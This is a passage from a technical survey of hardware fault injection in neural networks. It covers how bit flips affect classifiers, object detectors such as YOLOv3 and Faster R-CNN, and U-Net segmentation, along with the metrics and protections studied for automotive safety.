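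Lower precision improves fault tolerance mainly when it reduces the range of numbers the format can represent. Li and colleagues compared two 32-bit fixed-point formats, one with 21 bits before the binary point and one with 5. In AlexNet, faults changed the label 240 times as often with the wider-range format. Reagen and colleagues made one digit classifier ten times more tolerant by going from 16-bit to 8-bit weights, which they attribute mostly to removing one unneeded bit before the binary point.

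A bit flip can change a value far more in a 32-bit floating-point format than in a 16-bit one. Flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 gives 1.7 × 10^38 in the 32-bit format and 32,768 in the 16-bit format. Switching from 32 to 16 bits lowered the share of faults that were harmful from 1.62 to 0.28 percent for NiN, but only from 0.38 to 0.32 percent for AlexNet.

In a number format with a narrow range, the errors that remain are harder to detect because they look like ordinary values. Li and colleagues built a detector that raises an alarm when an activation leaves its normal range. It caught 92.5 percent of the harmful faults on average, but they excluded the two narrow fixed-point formats from that test because they expected it to work poorly there. An engineer who switches to a narrower format may therefore have fewer failures but detect a smaller share of them.

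### Whether a changed label means harm

In most of these results, every changed label counts as equally bad. But a self-driving car that mistakes a bus for a taxi would probably still brake, while one that mistakes it for an albatross might not. *Characterizing Deep Learning Neural Network Failures between Algorithmic Inaccuracy and Transient Hardware* (Laskar, Rahman et al., 2022) uses this example to motivate comparing the mistakes that faults cause with those that classifiers make without faults.

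One study sorted the classes of ImageNet and of CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes, by how a car should react to each object. People, two-wheelers, four-wheelers, large animals, and buildings and landscape each formed a safety-relevant group, and ImageNet had a further group for emergency vehicles. The remaining classes, such as household objects and small animals, were not safety-relevant. Under the study's rule, a mistake is safety-critical if the original label belongs to a safety-relevant group and the new label lies outside that group. Mistaking a boy for a car or a flower is therefore safety-critical, while mistaking a boy for a girl is not. Mistaking a flower for a boy is also excluded, on the grounds that the car would only be too cautious.

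Without faults, fewer than 10 percent of the mistakes on ImageNet and about 20 percent of those on CIFAR-100 were safety-critical. Among the label changes that faults caused, the average shares were 26 percent on ImageNet and 37 percent on CIFAR-100. Laskar and colleagues put the increases at 4.1 and 2.3 times, respectively. In the 2024 extension, Rahman and colleagues regrouped the ImageNet classes in two other ways, for example by merging all road vehicles, and the safety-critical share was again much higher among label changes caused by faults.

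The likely reason is that ordinary mistakes are usually between similar objects, while a large numerical error can produce almost any label. About 30 percent of the ImageNet test images showed safety-relevant objects. If a fault replaced the label with a random one, somewhat fewer than 30 percent of the changes would be safety-critical, because some new labels would fall in the same group by chance. The measured share was 26 percent, which fits this explanation.

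However, the ratio compares the kinds of mistakes, not how often they happen. ResNet-50 mislabels about 25 percent of ImageNet images without any fault. If 7 percent of those mistakes are safety-critical, they affect 1.8 percent of all images. When a fault occurs, it changes ResNet-50's label in about 1.7 percent of runs. If 26 percent of those changes are safety-critical, they affect 0.4 percent of runs with a fault. Very few runs have a fault, so ordinary errors would still cause far more dangerous mislabels.

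The figures for single networks are also rough. The researchers injected 3,000 faults into images that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, and only about 50 changed the label. With so few changes, a share of 26 percent has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The averages over a dozen or so networks are more dependable.

The grouping depends on judgement. A car that brakes hard for a flower can be hit from behind, yet the rule counts that mistake as harmless. Two mistakes with the same pair of labels can also differ in danger, because the labels do not record how far away the object is or whether it is in the car's path.

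## Fault injection in object detectors

A fault can change a classifier's answer only by replacing the label, but it can make a detector add, remove, move or relabel boxes, and one flipped bit may do all of this in a single image. Fernandes dos Santos (2018), in *Kernel and layer vulnerability factor*, notes that object detection falls under the strictest level of the automotive safety standard ISO 26262. At that level, a component must detect 99 percent of faults and may fail at most ten times in a billion hours.

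Much of the evidence on random bit flips in detectors comes from 2022 experiments by Qutub and colleagues at Intel. They tested two one-stage detectors, YOLOv3 and RetinaNet, and one two-stage detector, Faster R-CNN. They ran all three on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. They also ran YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN on KITTI, a set of driving scenes, and YOLOv3 on Lyft, another driving set.

For each pairing of detector and dataset, the researchers used 1,000 images and injected 50,000 single-bit flips into neurons and another 50,000 into weights, one per run. All values were 32-bit floating-point numbers, and all flips were in convolutional layers.

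### Counting corrupted images

A car's software acts on one frame after another, so Qutub and colleagues measured how often a fault corrupts the detections in a frame. Their image-wise vulnerability metric for object detection (IVMOD) compares the number of false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN) in an image with and without the fault.

Both counts depend on how the predicted boxes match the real ones. For each image, the method calculates the IoU of every predicted box with every real box. It rules out pairs with an IoU below 0.5 or different classes, then uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the best overall matching. Unmatched boxes count as false positives and unmatched objects as false negatives, so a well-placed box with the wrong class produces one of each. Engineers can loosen the class rule, for example by accepting "van" for "car", if the system mainly needs to detect that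 something is there.

The usual matching for AP goes through the predicted boxes in order of decreasing confidence and matches each one to the unmatched real object with which it has the highest IoU, provided the overlap is sufficient. Suppose two pedestrians, A and B, stand close together. Box 1 has an IoU of 0.60 with A and 0.55 with B, while box 2 has an IoU of 0.70 with A and too little overlap with B to match it. If box 1 is more confident, it is matched to A, box 2 is a false positive, and B is missed. If a fault makes box 2 more confident than box 1, box 2 is matched to A and box 1 to B, so the error counts change although neither box has moved. The Hungarian algorithm pairs box 1 with B and box 2 with A in both cases.

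IVMOD has one version for silent corruption and one for detectable errors:

IVMOD_SDC = (1/*N*) × Σ [(FP_fault ≠ FP_orig or FN_fault ≠ FN_orig) and no Inf or NaN]

IVMOD_DUE = (1/*N*) × Σ [Inf or NaN]

Here *N* is the number of runs, and each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. If 300 of 10,000 runs have changed counts and another 90 produce an infinity or a NaN, IVMOD_SDC is 3 percent and IVMOD_DUE is 0.9 percent. The formula can leave out true positives because every real object is either found or missed.

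In the experiments, IVMOD_SDC ranged from 0.4 to 1.8 percent for neuron faults and from 1.5 to 4.2 percent for weight faults. Infinities and NaNs appeared in about 0.9 percent of the neuron-fault runs of YOLOv3 and in at most about 0.1 percent of all other runs.

As in classifiers, the damage came from the high exponent bits. Weight faults added false boxes almost only when they flipped the top exponent bit, while neuron faults could do so by flipping any of the top three. The top exponent bit is one of 32, or 3.1 percent of the bits, and weight faults corrupted 3.2 percent of YOLOv3's KITTI images, so nearly every flip of that bit must have corrupted the image. For Faster R-CNN, weight faults corrupted 1.5 to 1.8 percent of images, which suggests that about half of these flips did no damage.

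A silent corruption rate of 3 percent is high by automotive standards. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues put the chance of a flip in a network's weights at 10 percent per month, or about 137,000 flips in a billion hours. If 3 percent of them silently corrupt the output, there would be about 4,100 corruptions, roughly 400 times the limit of ten failures. Not all of these would endanger anyone, but a car that relied on the network's own resilience would probably exceed the limit by a wide margin, so its memory needs protection as well.

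### Why average precision misleads

Before 2022, researchers usually judged faulty detectors by AP or by precision and recall over a whole test set. Qutub and colleagues calculated both AP and IVMOD, and the two measures gave sharply different results.

On KITTI, weight faults cut YOLOv3's AP50 from 89.4 to 34.4 percent, although only about 3 percent of images were corrupted. AP50 is the mean AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Faster R-CNN's AP50 changed by no more than about 0.8 percent in any test. Under weight faults, YOLOv3 had about twice as many corrupted images as Faster R-CNN but lost roughly 70 times as much AP50.

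For example, suppose ten images contain one object each, and a detector finds eight of the ten objects with no false boxes. Precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.8, so AP is 0.80. Now suppose a fault adds 20 false boxes to one image, all with higher confidence than the correct boxes, so that they rank first. Precision is then 1/21 after the first correct box and rises to 8/28, or 0.286, after the eighth. The standard smoothing applies that highest value to every lower recall, so AP falls to 0.8 × 0.286 = 0.23.

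If the 20 false boxes instead have the lowest confidence, they rank after the eighth correct box. They do not increase recall, and AP stays at 0.80. The table shows two more variations.

| Effect of the fault | AP | Images corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0 of 10 |
| 20 false boxes in one image, highest confidence | 0.23 | 1 of 10 |
| 2 false boxes in every image, highest confidence | 0.23 | 10 of 10 |
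| 20 false boxes in one image, lowest confidence | 0.80 | 1 of 10 |
| One correct box lost | 0.70 | 1 of 10 |

AP pools the boxes from all the images, so it cannot distinguish one ruined frame from ten slightly damaged ones. IVMOD can, but it gives the same result for 20 false boxes in an image as for one lost box.

The results for YOLOv3 on KITTI resemble the second row. Weight faults added an average of 59 false boxes to each image they corrupted, which amounts to roughly 1,900 per 1,000 images across all images tested. The average confidence of the boxes in the corrupted images rose from 0.52 to 1.00, so the false boxes ranked at the top.

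Neuron faults corrupted 0.7 percent of Faster R-CNN's results on KITTI, and the affected images lost a third of their correct boxes on average. If every image has the same number of objects, that is about 0.2 percent of all correct boxes. AP50 changed by less than 0.1 percent, even though a car using the detector could have missed several vehicles at once in the affected frames.

Averaging over classes exaggerates the effect on rare objects because every class gets the same weight. In the example, 20 confident false boxes lowered AP by 57 points in a class with ten objects. In a class with 1,000 objects, 800 of them found, precision would still reach 800/820 and AP would fall only from 0.80 to 0.78.

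The AP50 of 34.4 percent also comes from conditions that no car would encounter, because every image in the test had a flipped bit. Almost all frames in a real drive are free of faults, so the score over the whole drive would be practically the same as for a fault-free detector. The drop is a useful warning that some faults produce many confident false boxes, but it is little help in estimating how often a car would encounter these faults.

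### How badly the images were damaged

IVMOD gives the probability of a corrupted image, so Qutub and colleagues measured the severity separately. For each corrupted image they counted the added false boxes and the share of correct boxes lost:

ΔFP = FP_fault − FP_orig

ΔFN = (TP_orig − TP_fault) / TP_orig

They also measured area, because a car plans its path through the space that appears free. The wrongly occupied area is the share of the image that only boxes from the faulty run cover. The wrongly cleared area is the share of the area of all fault-free boxes that no box from the faulty run covers. In the table, the figure before each slash is for neuron faults and the one after it is for weight faults.

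| Detector and dataset | False boxes added | Correct boxes lost (%) | Image wrongly occupied (%) | Detected area wrongly cleared (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, COCO | 333 / 198 | 42 / 23 | 37 / 40 | 4 / 15 |
| YOLOv3, KITTI | 36 / 59 | 41 / 22 | 63 / 81 | 5 / 3 |
| YOLOv3, Lyft | 174 / 145 | 47 / 21 | 60 / 79 | 5 / 7 |
| RetinaNet, COCO | 33 / 7 | 16 / 4 | 0.7 / 1.5 | 53 / 42 |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 0 / 0 | 25 / 10 | 1.7 / 0.3 | 41 / 78 |
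| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0 / 0 | 33 / 30 | 0 / 0 | 40 / 86 |

The number of false boxes does not reliably indicate how much of the image they cover. Neuron faults caused YOLOv3 to produce nine times as many false boxes on COCO as on KITTI, but the false boxes on KITTI covered far more of the image. The average box in a corrupted KITTI image was 15 times as large as it was without the fault.

YOLOv3 also lost over 40 percent of its correct boxes under neuron faults, yet only about 5 percent of the detected area was left without a box. This is probably because false boxes covered the places where the real objects had been detected. A car might still avoid such a place, though its information about what was there would be wrong. Most of the false boxes were not real objects that had been given a wrong label or a displaced outline. Ignoring class or position when matching boxes accounted for at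 most about three false boxes per image for YOLOv3.

RetinaNet's errors resembled those of the one-stage YOLOv3 when measured by box count, but those of the two-stage Faster R-CNN when measured by free space. It gained false boxes, as YOLOv3 did, but they covered about 1 percent of the image. The larger effect, similar to that in Faster R-CNN, was that about half of the area it had originally detected was no longer covered by any box.

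The figures for Faster R-CNN on KITTI are hard to reconcile. Weight faults removed 30 percent of the correct boxes and left the average box size almost unchanged, but they cleared 86 percent of the detected area. If the lost boxes were average-sized, the cleared area should be closer to 30 percent. The averages may weight the images differently, so the 86 percent is better evidence that very large losses occur than that they are typical.

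### What IVMOD leaves out

IVMOD compares totals, so it does not change if two errors cancel out. Suppose a detector normally finds a cyclist and misses a pedestrian. If a fault makes it find the pedestrian and miss the cyclist, there is still one false negative, so IVMOD does not register any corruption. The same happens if a false box moves from the pavement into the car's lane. Matching the faulty boxes to the fault-free ones would reveal both changes.

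The formula also counts improvements as corruptions, because one of the totals changes when a fault removes a false box or reveals a missed object. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023), in *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*, used a one-sided version that counts an image only if false or missed objects increase. They ran 100 faults on each of 100 images for two classifiers and the detectors YOLOv3, RetinaNet and SSD (another one-stage detector). Silent corruption was typically around 1 to 3 percent. The one-sided version excludes improvements but still does not register a change when one missed object replaces another.

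IVMOD depends on which boxes the detector reports, though not on how they rank by confidence. In images that neuron faults later corrupted, RetinaNet's fault-free boxes had an average confidence of only 0.11, so many of them must have been boxes that a car would ignore. If a fault pushes one such box over the detector's low cutoff, the image counts as corrupt. Raising the cutoff to the level that the car uses would give a more relevant rate of corrupted images.

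Other researchers begin by asking whether an error matters. In beam tests on YOLOv3, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues call an error critical if it affects the detection and tolerable otherwise. Qutub and colleagues object to an earlier study of this kind because it combined precision and recall over all images, which hides how many frames are affected. A sensible compromise would be to count affected images, as IVMOD does, and report their share at several levels of severity.

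A detector can also fail by producing its output too late. Non-maximum suppression takes longer when it receives more candidate boxes, and an attacker can exploit this. In *Bit-Flip Induced Latency Attacks in Object Detection*, Sistla, Wen and colleagues (2025) increased the processing time by up to 71.6 milliseconds, or 20.4 times, with 31 deliberately chosen bit flips. At 30 frames per second, that delay is longer than two frames. Neither AP nor IVMOD would show the delay if the final boxes were correct.

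### Faults that persist through a video

A false bounding box that appears in only one frame may do little harm, since a car's tracking software can discard it. Qutub and colleagues therefore tested whether permanent faults produce errors that last long enough to pass through a tracker.

The experiments used YOLOv3 and a sequence of 126 frames from a front camera in the Lyft dataset. In each of 1,000 runs for neurons and 1,000 for weights, one exponent bit was stuck at 1 throughout the sequence. The experiments excluded mantissa bits and stuck-at-0 faults, which had no visible effect in earlier tests. The results were then scaled to represent all 32 bits.

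Their simple tracker follows pixels rather than objects. It treats a pixel as persistent if it is wrongly occupied in at least 10 of 15 frames. To allow for movement, it also accepts a pixel if another within 50 pixels meets this condition. The researchers chose 15 frames to represent half a second, their estimate of the critical time for reacting to a false object.

| Persistent false objects | Neuron faults | Weight faults |
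|---|---|---|
| Any size | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Over 15% of the image | 0.9% | 2.9% |

Almost all the persistent false objects from weight faults were large. When the top exponent bit of a weight was stuck at 1, the chance of a persistent false object was 96 percent, and the object covered more than 81 percent of the image on average. Faults in this bit account for almost all the persistent false objects, since a 96 percent chance for one of 32 bits contributes 3.0 percentage points to the average over all bits. Persistent gaps, where real objects remained missing, were much less likely, although in some cases they covered over 60 percent of the area of the correctly detected objects.

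The results for weights also apply to transient flips that stay in memory. The 2022 tests of transient faults restored each weight after one image, but a car that keeps its detector's weights in memory for a whole journey could detect the same false object in every frame.

But a false object that fills four-fifths of the image is easy to recognise as an error. A car could reject it with a simple check on box size or by comparing the camera with another sensor. The danger depends on what the car does next, which the experiment did not simulate. Missed objects were rarer in this test, but they are harder to notice because an empty road is a normal output.

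Large errors can also be detected from activations inside the network. Geissler and colleagues observed that harmful memory faults typically raise a few activations greatly, while a noisy image shifts many activations slightly. They trained a small decision tree to recognise both patterns. For YOLOv3 on COCO, it needed to monitor only two of the 75 convolutional layers and caught about 97 percent of the silent corruptions from memory faults and damaged images. In the test data, one kind of case, faulty or fault-free, was about twice as common as the other. On a road, where faults are extremely rare, even a low rate of false alarms could produce far more alarms than real faults.

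These results come from one detector and one short video. The next step would be to repeat the test with a two-stage detector, whose errors would more likely be persistently missed objects than persistent false ones.

### Newer detectors

Many newer detectors use transformers, whose attention layers combine features from distant parts of an image, whereas a convolution works on a small neighbourhood. In *Global Clipper*, Syed, Paulitsch and colleagues (2024) compared two transformer detectors, DINO-DETR and Lite-DETR, with YOLOv3 and SSD. They used the fault injection tool PyTorchALFI to run about 3.3 million inferences on COCO, KITTI and the driving dataset BDD100K. PyTorchALFI, described in *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models*, attaches to a network's layers at runtime, corrupts chosen weights or neurons, and calculates the rates of silent and detectable errors.

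The transformers were generally more resilient than the convolutional detectors to single flips and to ten flips at once. On KITTI, weight faults lowered DINO-DETR's AP50 from 86.9 to 81.6 percent, a loss of 5.3 points and about a tenth of what YOLOv3 lost on the same dataset in 2022. However, transformers can still detect nonexistent objects with high confidence. In one example, a single flip in an attention layer of DINO-DETR filled a scene with them.

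The researchers injected faults into the linear layers of the transformers' attention blocks and into the convolutional layers of YOLOv3 and SSD. The results support the claim that attention layers tolerate bit flips better than convolutional layers do. They are weaker evidence that a complete transformer detector is safer, because DINO-DETR also has a convolutional backbone, ResNet-50, and a fault there can spread to all later layers.

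The failure rates are also not directly comparable with those from 2022, because Syed and colleagues add silent and detectable errors together and count only flips in the sign bit and the eight exponent bits. Before protection, up to about 6 percent of inferences were faulty. If flips in the other 23 bits are harmless, the equivalent rate for flips across all 32 bits is about 1.7 percent, which is within the range that Qutub and colleagues found.

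The study's main purpose was to test Global Clipper, a protection method that replaces any value outside the normal range with zero. Earlier range limits act mainly after activation functions and leave the linear layers inside attention blocks exposed, but Global Clipper covers these layers too. In DINO-DETR, it reduced the rate of faulty detections to nearly zero for neuron faults and to less than about 3 percent for weight faults. Lite-DETR needed a variant that limits out-of-range values in the linear layers without setting them to zero, and its rate for neuron faults fell from 4.5 to 0.5 percent. This fits the prediction that range limits should prevent many failures in floating-point networks.

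A study of deliberate attacks reverses the contrast between one-stage and two-stage detectors. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025) flipped the sign bits of chosen weights. Their basic method needs no images and selects the largest weights in the first ten layers, with at most one from each convolutional kernel. Flipping two chosen sign bits removed 99.8 percent of ResNet-50's accuracy. By contrast, 100,000 random flips did not consistently lower accuracy in many of the 48 ImageNet classifiers they tested.

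The detection experiments attacked only the backbone and measured box AP on COCO at the benchmark's usual ten IoU thresholds. Mask R-CNN is a version of Faster R-CNN that also outlines each object, and YOLOv8-seg is a one-stage network that detects and outlines objects.

| Detector | No flips | One flip | Two flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
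| YOLOv8-seg | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The two-stage detectors lost more than 97 percent of their AP after a single flip, compared with 84 percent for the one-stage detector. In one example, Mask R-CNN still outlined a dog accurately but gave it the wrong class. YOLOv8-seg missed the dog and reported a bird on its tail.

The type of flip probably explains much of the difference from the 2022 results. A sign flip distorts a feature without creating the extreme values that can push many of YOLOv3's candidates over the confidence threshold at once. In the sign-flip attack, the altered weights also stay in place for the whole test set, so they can affect every image and lower AP even without producing many false boxes. The contrast between architectures thus seems to depend on extreme values as well as on how each detector selects its boxes. YOLOv8-seg and Mask R-CNN also have different backbones,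 so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of stages.

Munir (2026), in *Reliability Analysis techniques for Deep Learning-Based Automotive Perception*, tested YOLOP, which detects objects and also segments lane lines and the drivable road. Munir mostly injected random noise rather than bit flips, adding it to groups of weights in patterns that imitate hardware damage, such as a whole row. Damaging a row of weights did considerably more harm than damaging a single weight. The damage mostly distorted shapes, especially lane lines, rather than making detection collapse, and detection confidence held up comparatively well. This is consistent with the idea that YOLO produces floods of false boxes only when faults create extreme values. Munir ran 385 scenarios per pattern, which gives a margin of error of 5 percentage points, too wide to separate patterns with similar failure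 rates.

In programmable chips, a bit flip can alter the circuit instead of a number. Brown (2026), in *The Reliability of YOLO Object Detection on the AMD Versal*, trained YOLO networks to find aeroplanes in satellite images and injected faults into the memory that configures the chip's logic. With AMD's ready-made accelerator, up to 9 percent of the faults caused a hang or silent corruption, depending on the configuration and the size of the network. In Brown's own hardware design, 2.55 percent of faults had an effect, and running three copies of the circuit with a majority vote cut this rate by a factor of four to five. These rates are not directly comparable with IVMOD because they include hangs and because most configuration bits do not correspond to any weight or neuron.

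"Fault injection" can also mean degrading the input images. *Hardware Utilization and Inference Performance of Edge Object Detection Under Fault Injection* (2026) covers recent YOLO versions, including YOLOv10 and YOLOv11, using about 350,000 generated images with blur, bad weather, poor light and lens distortion. The hardware computes correctly throughout, so the results do not show how these versions respond to flipped bits.

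A similar gap exists for 3D detectors, which find objects in the point clouds that laser scanners record. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines attacks on the input points, which mostly caused detectors to miss objects. Under one type of attack, a transformer-based component meant to recover missed objects increased the misses, because its attention let noise from distant points reach the features of real objects. The error from a flipped bit might spread in the same way, but a flip can make one value enormous, whereas an attack on the input changes many values slightly. Researchers would need to inject hardware faults into 3D detectors to learn whether false or missing objects would dominate.

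## Fault injection in segmentation networks

A fault in a segmentation network can change the label of one pixel at the edge of a cloud or relabel a whole street as sky. Researchers therefore have to measure how much of the segmentation map changed and decide how much change counts as a failure. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues ran the most detailed tests of single bit flips, using a U-Net that labels driving scenes.

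### Injecting faults into a U-Net

In a U-Net, the encoder half shrinks the image, the decoder half enlarges it again, and skip connections link matching levels. This U-Net has five levels, six output classes and 31.14 million parameters. Its input is hyperspectral, meaning each pixel records many more wavelengths than an ordinary camera's red, green and blue.

The researchers sorted the parameters into 100 sets, such as the weights of one layer or its biases, and flipped 1,550 bits in each set, one at a time. They flipped only the top 12 of the 32 bit positions because a short trial over all 32 had shown that the lower mantissa bits have little effect. For every flip, they ran ten test images and compared the labels with the fault-free output. They report the error rate as the share of pixels that changed class.

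A sample of 1,550 bit flips per parameter set gives a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points at 95 percent confidence for the set as a whole. The usual formula assumes a yes-or-no result, but the sample is also large enough for a share of pixels, which can take any value from 0 to 1, because such a share never varies more than a yes-or-no result with the same average. With the flips spread evenly over 12 bit positions, each position in a set gets only about 129 flips, and the margin for that position grows to almost 9 points.

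Gavarini, Ruospo and Sanchez (2023), in *A Fast Reliability Analysis of Image Segmentation Neural Networks*, sampled 0.07 percent of all possible faults in a U-Net, which was enough to rank its layers and bit positions with an error margin of 1 percentage point at 99 percent confidence. A random fault injection campaign and a poorly specified statistical campaign both missed some of the network's critical features.

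Ruospo and colleagues found that the same approach required injecting 1.21 percent of the faults in the classifier ResNet-20 and 0.55 percent in MobileNetV2. For a U-Net with 31 million 32-bit parameters, 0.07 percent would still be about 1.4 million stuck-at faults. An exhaustive check like the one on ResNet-20 would take 63 years on this U-Net at one fault per second.

### Exponent bits

Flips of the top exponent bit caused most of the damage, as they do in classifiers. *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2025) reports that, in the same U-Net design, flipping this bit changed 35.45 percent of the pixels on average, compared with 4.21 percent across the sign and exponent bits. If the 4.21 percent average weights the nine bits equally, the top exponent bit accounts for more than 90 percent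 of the changed pixels.

If mantissa flips are harmless, a bit flip changes the predicted class of about 1.2 percent of pixels, averaged over all 32 bits. In classifiers, between 0.1 and 1.6 percent of faults changed the label. This segmentation network therefore looks about as resilient as a classifier when measured by the share of decisions that change, as expected from the argument about counting rules.

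However, the 1.2 percent figure probably overstates the effect of a random particle strike, because it counts each parameter set equally, regardless of size. The U-Net's second convolution has 9,216 weights and 32 biases, so a random flip there is 288 times as likely to hit a weight as a bias.

Lower exponent bits can also be dangerous. One bias in the last layer of a compressed version of the network has the value 0.1066 and the exponent 01111011. Flipping the second 0 gives 01111111 and multiplies the bias by 16, to 1.71. The last layer adds this bias to one class's score at every pixel, and those scores range only from about −8 to 15, so some pixels are likely to change class. Flipping any of the four 1s to the left of that 0 only shrinks an already small bias, but a rule that ranks bits by position alone would protect those four before the 0.

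### Normalisation and skip connections

The most sensitive parameters in the U-Net belong to batch normalisation, a step that rescales each feature map after a convolution:

output = *γ* × (*x* − mean) / √variance + *β*.

The mean and variance come from the training data, and the network learns *γ* and *β*. In this U-Net, *γ* lies between 0.1 and 2 and is often close to 1. Flipping the top exponent bit turns a *γ* above 1 into NaN, a *γ* of exactly 1 into infinity, and a *γ* of 0.1 into 3.4 × 10^37. Dividing by the square root of the variance, which is usually well below 1, can push this last value past the largest number the format can hold. A NaN spreads through every later layer and ruins the whole map.

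In the classifier AlexNet, a different kind of normalisation protected the first two layers because a huge error also enlarged the divisor. Batch normalisation, whose divisor is fixed after training, widened the range of values in the U-Net. ResNet classifiers also use batch normalisation, so this weakness probably comes from the normalisation layer rather than from segmentation.

Some of this damage would be easy to detect because it produces NaNs. Flipping the top exponent bit gives NaN for parameters between 1 and 2, which made up 8.12 percent of the parameters on average. If each NaN corrupts the entire map, NaNs account for a little under a quarter of the damage from flipping that bit. Qutub and colleagues counted runs with NaNs as detectable errors in their tests of object detectors, but here they are part of the error rate.

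Errors in weights do more harm in the early encoder than in the decoder, partly because skip connections give them a short route to the output. The first five convolutions also have larger weights than the rest of the encoder. Errors in biases do more harm in the decoder. Flipping the top exponent bit can make a bias huge without changing its sign, and the next ReLU blocks the bias only if it is negative. In the decoder's last 3 × 3 convolution, 94 percent of the biases are positive, compared with 9 percent in the encoder's fourth.

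Errors in the bottom layers of the U-Net, which hold most of the parameters, barely affect the output. The weights in these layers are so close to zero that even an enormous error tends to vanish in the next multiplication. NaN errors are the exception, because NaN times zero is still NaN. The bottom layers do help segmentation, since U-Nets trained with fewer levels and filters segmented the scenes considerably worse.

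Classifier studies disagree about whether early or late layers are more sensitive to faults. In this U-Net, the layers at both ends are sensitive and those in the middle are not. Protecting only the layers that were vulnerable in a classifier could therefore leave important parts of a U-Net exposed, even if the two networks share a backbone.

Engineers can remove *γ* by merging each normalisation step into the convolution before it, a common way to speed up a network. When Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues did this, faults in the bottom layers no longer caused any errors, and convolution weights became less sensitive to faults. But the merged biases were larger. In the first layer, all 32 biases were between −1 and 1 before the merger, and only 15 were afterwards. Faults in the merged biases then did more damage.

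The researchers also adjusted risky parameters to safer values. For example, 0.0626 has an exponent that is one flip away from 01111111. Reducing the number to just under 0.0625 changes it by less than 0.2 percent but gives it an exponent that no single flip can turn into 01111111. This needs no extra memory or computing time. In the original network, a cautious setting altered 5,993 parameters without lowering accuracy. When the researchers then flipped the risky top exponent bits, 0.72 percent of pixels changed, compared with 7.76 percent before the adjustment. A less cautious setting altered 21,544 parameters, each by no more than about 5 percent, and the IoU over all pixels fell from 94.71 to 8.76 percent even without injected faults.

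### Smaller and simpler versions

Small onboard computers often need a compressed network. Two compression methods are pruning, which here means deleting whole filters that contribute little, and quantisation, which replaces floating-point numbers with integers. In this case the weights became 8-bit integers and the biases 32-bit.

| Version | Parameters | Memory | Pixels changed per flip |
|---|---|---|---|
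| 32-bit, original | 31.14 million | 118.77 MB | 4.21% |
| 32-bit, pruned | 0.31 million | 1.24 MB | 6.16% |
| 8-bit, pruned | 0.31 million | 0.31 MB | 0.76% |

Pruning removed 99 percent of the parameters and hardly affected accuracy, but the average damage per bit flip rose by almost half. Flips in many of the deleted filters had been harmless. The error rate rose most in the encoder layers that lost the most filters.

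A pruned network also offers particles a smaller target, so fewer of its bits flip. If pruning removed only parameters whose corruption is harmless, the total number of failures would stay the same, because there would be a hundred times fewer flips and each would be a hundred times as likely to matter. Pruning therefore reduces failures only if it removes parameters that could have caused them. Even a tiny, unimportant weight can cause one, since a flip of its top exponent bit makes it enormous. Studies of classifiers also disagree about whether pruning helps. Among those that Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues review, one credits pruning with better resilience because the network occupies less of the chip, while another found that it gave no protection against deliberate bit flips.

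To estimate how often bits would flip, the researchers use a manufacturer's rate of 20 FIT (failures per billion hours) per megabit. They conclude that the unpruned 8-bit network would have five flips an hour, reaching 1,000 in 8.3 days. This rate appears to be a million times too high. The network occupies about 238 megabits, so the manufacturer's figure gives about 4,750 flips per billion hours, or one every 24 years. The pruned network would still have a hundred times fewer flips, but the tests in which they flipped up to 2,000 bits at once represent far harsher conditions than an ordinary car would meet.

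The drop from 6.16 to 0.76 percent in the table exaggerates the benefit of integers for an average parameter set, because the 32-bit figures leave out the mantissa bits while the 8-bit figure includes every bit. Averaged over all 32 bits, 6.16 percent becomes about 1.7 percent, so the improvement is a little more than twofold.

The improvement should be larger for a random flip, because almost all the remaining damage comes from the biases, which are a tiny part of the network. An 8-bit weight can't become NaN, infinity or 10^38, and flips in the weights changed almost nothing outside the first layer. Keeping three copies of the biases and taking a majority vote would therefore add little overhead and cover most of the risk. In many biases, the top half of the bits only repeats the sign, so those bits could hold an error-correcting code without extra memory.

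This agrees with the conclusion from classifiers that a narrower range of numbers improves fault tolerance. However, the researchers did not inject faults into the scale factors that each layer's integers share.

Their results for the last layer also show how sampling can mislead. They calculated that flipping the sign bit of one of the layer's six integer biases should change 63 percent of the pixels on average, but they measured 88 percent and attributed the difference to uneven sampling. Six 32-bit biases have only 192 possible single-bit flips, so they could easily have tested them all.

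### Deciding which changes are critical

To measure how often a car would receive a dangerously wrong segmentation map, researchers need a rule that classifies each map as dangerous or not. The average share of changed pixels doesn't show this.

Burel, Evans and Anghel injected faults into the segmentation network DeepLabV3+ and proposed four categories for their effects. A fault is masked if the network's output is bit-for-bit identical to the fault-free output. It has no impact if the scores change but every pixel keeps its label. It is tolerable if less than 1 percent of the pixels change label and no class appears or disappears, and critical otherwise.

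In *Transient Fault Tolerant Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2024), Iurada, Cavagnero and colleagues applied these categories to the related network DeepLabV3. They corrupted rows, columns or blocks of feature maps, reproducing error patterns that earlier researchers had seen in radiation tests. On the Cityscapes street scenes, 98 percent of the faults changed at least one label, but only 23 percent were critical.

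*APSS Metrics for Fault Detection* (Turco, Fezza and colleagues, 2025) describes a different rule that Gavarini and colleagues used for U-Net. The rule classifies each fault by how much it lowers the mIoU. A drop of up to 5 percent is accepted, a drop of 5 to 10 percent counts as a warning, and a larger drop counts as critical.

Suppose a fault relabels a 4,000-pixel pedestrian as road in a 2048 × 1024 Cityscapes image. The pedestrian covers 0.19 percent of the image. Suppose also that the image contains eight classes, the network labelled every pixel correctly before the fault, and the mIoU is averaged over only the classes present.

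| Rule | The only person in the image | 36,000 other "person" pixels remain |
|---|---|---|
| Any changed pixel | Error | Error |
| Burel and colleagues | Critical, because a class disappears | Tolerable |
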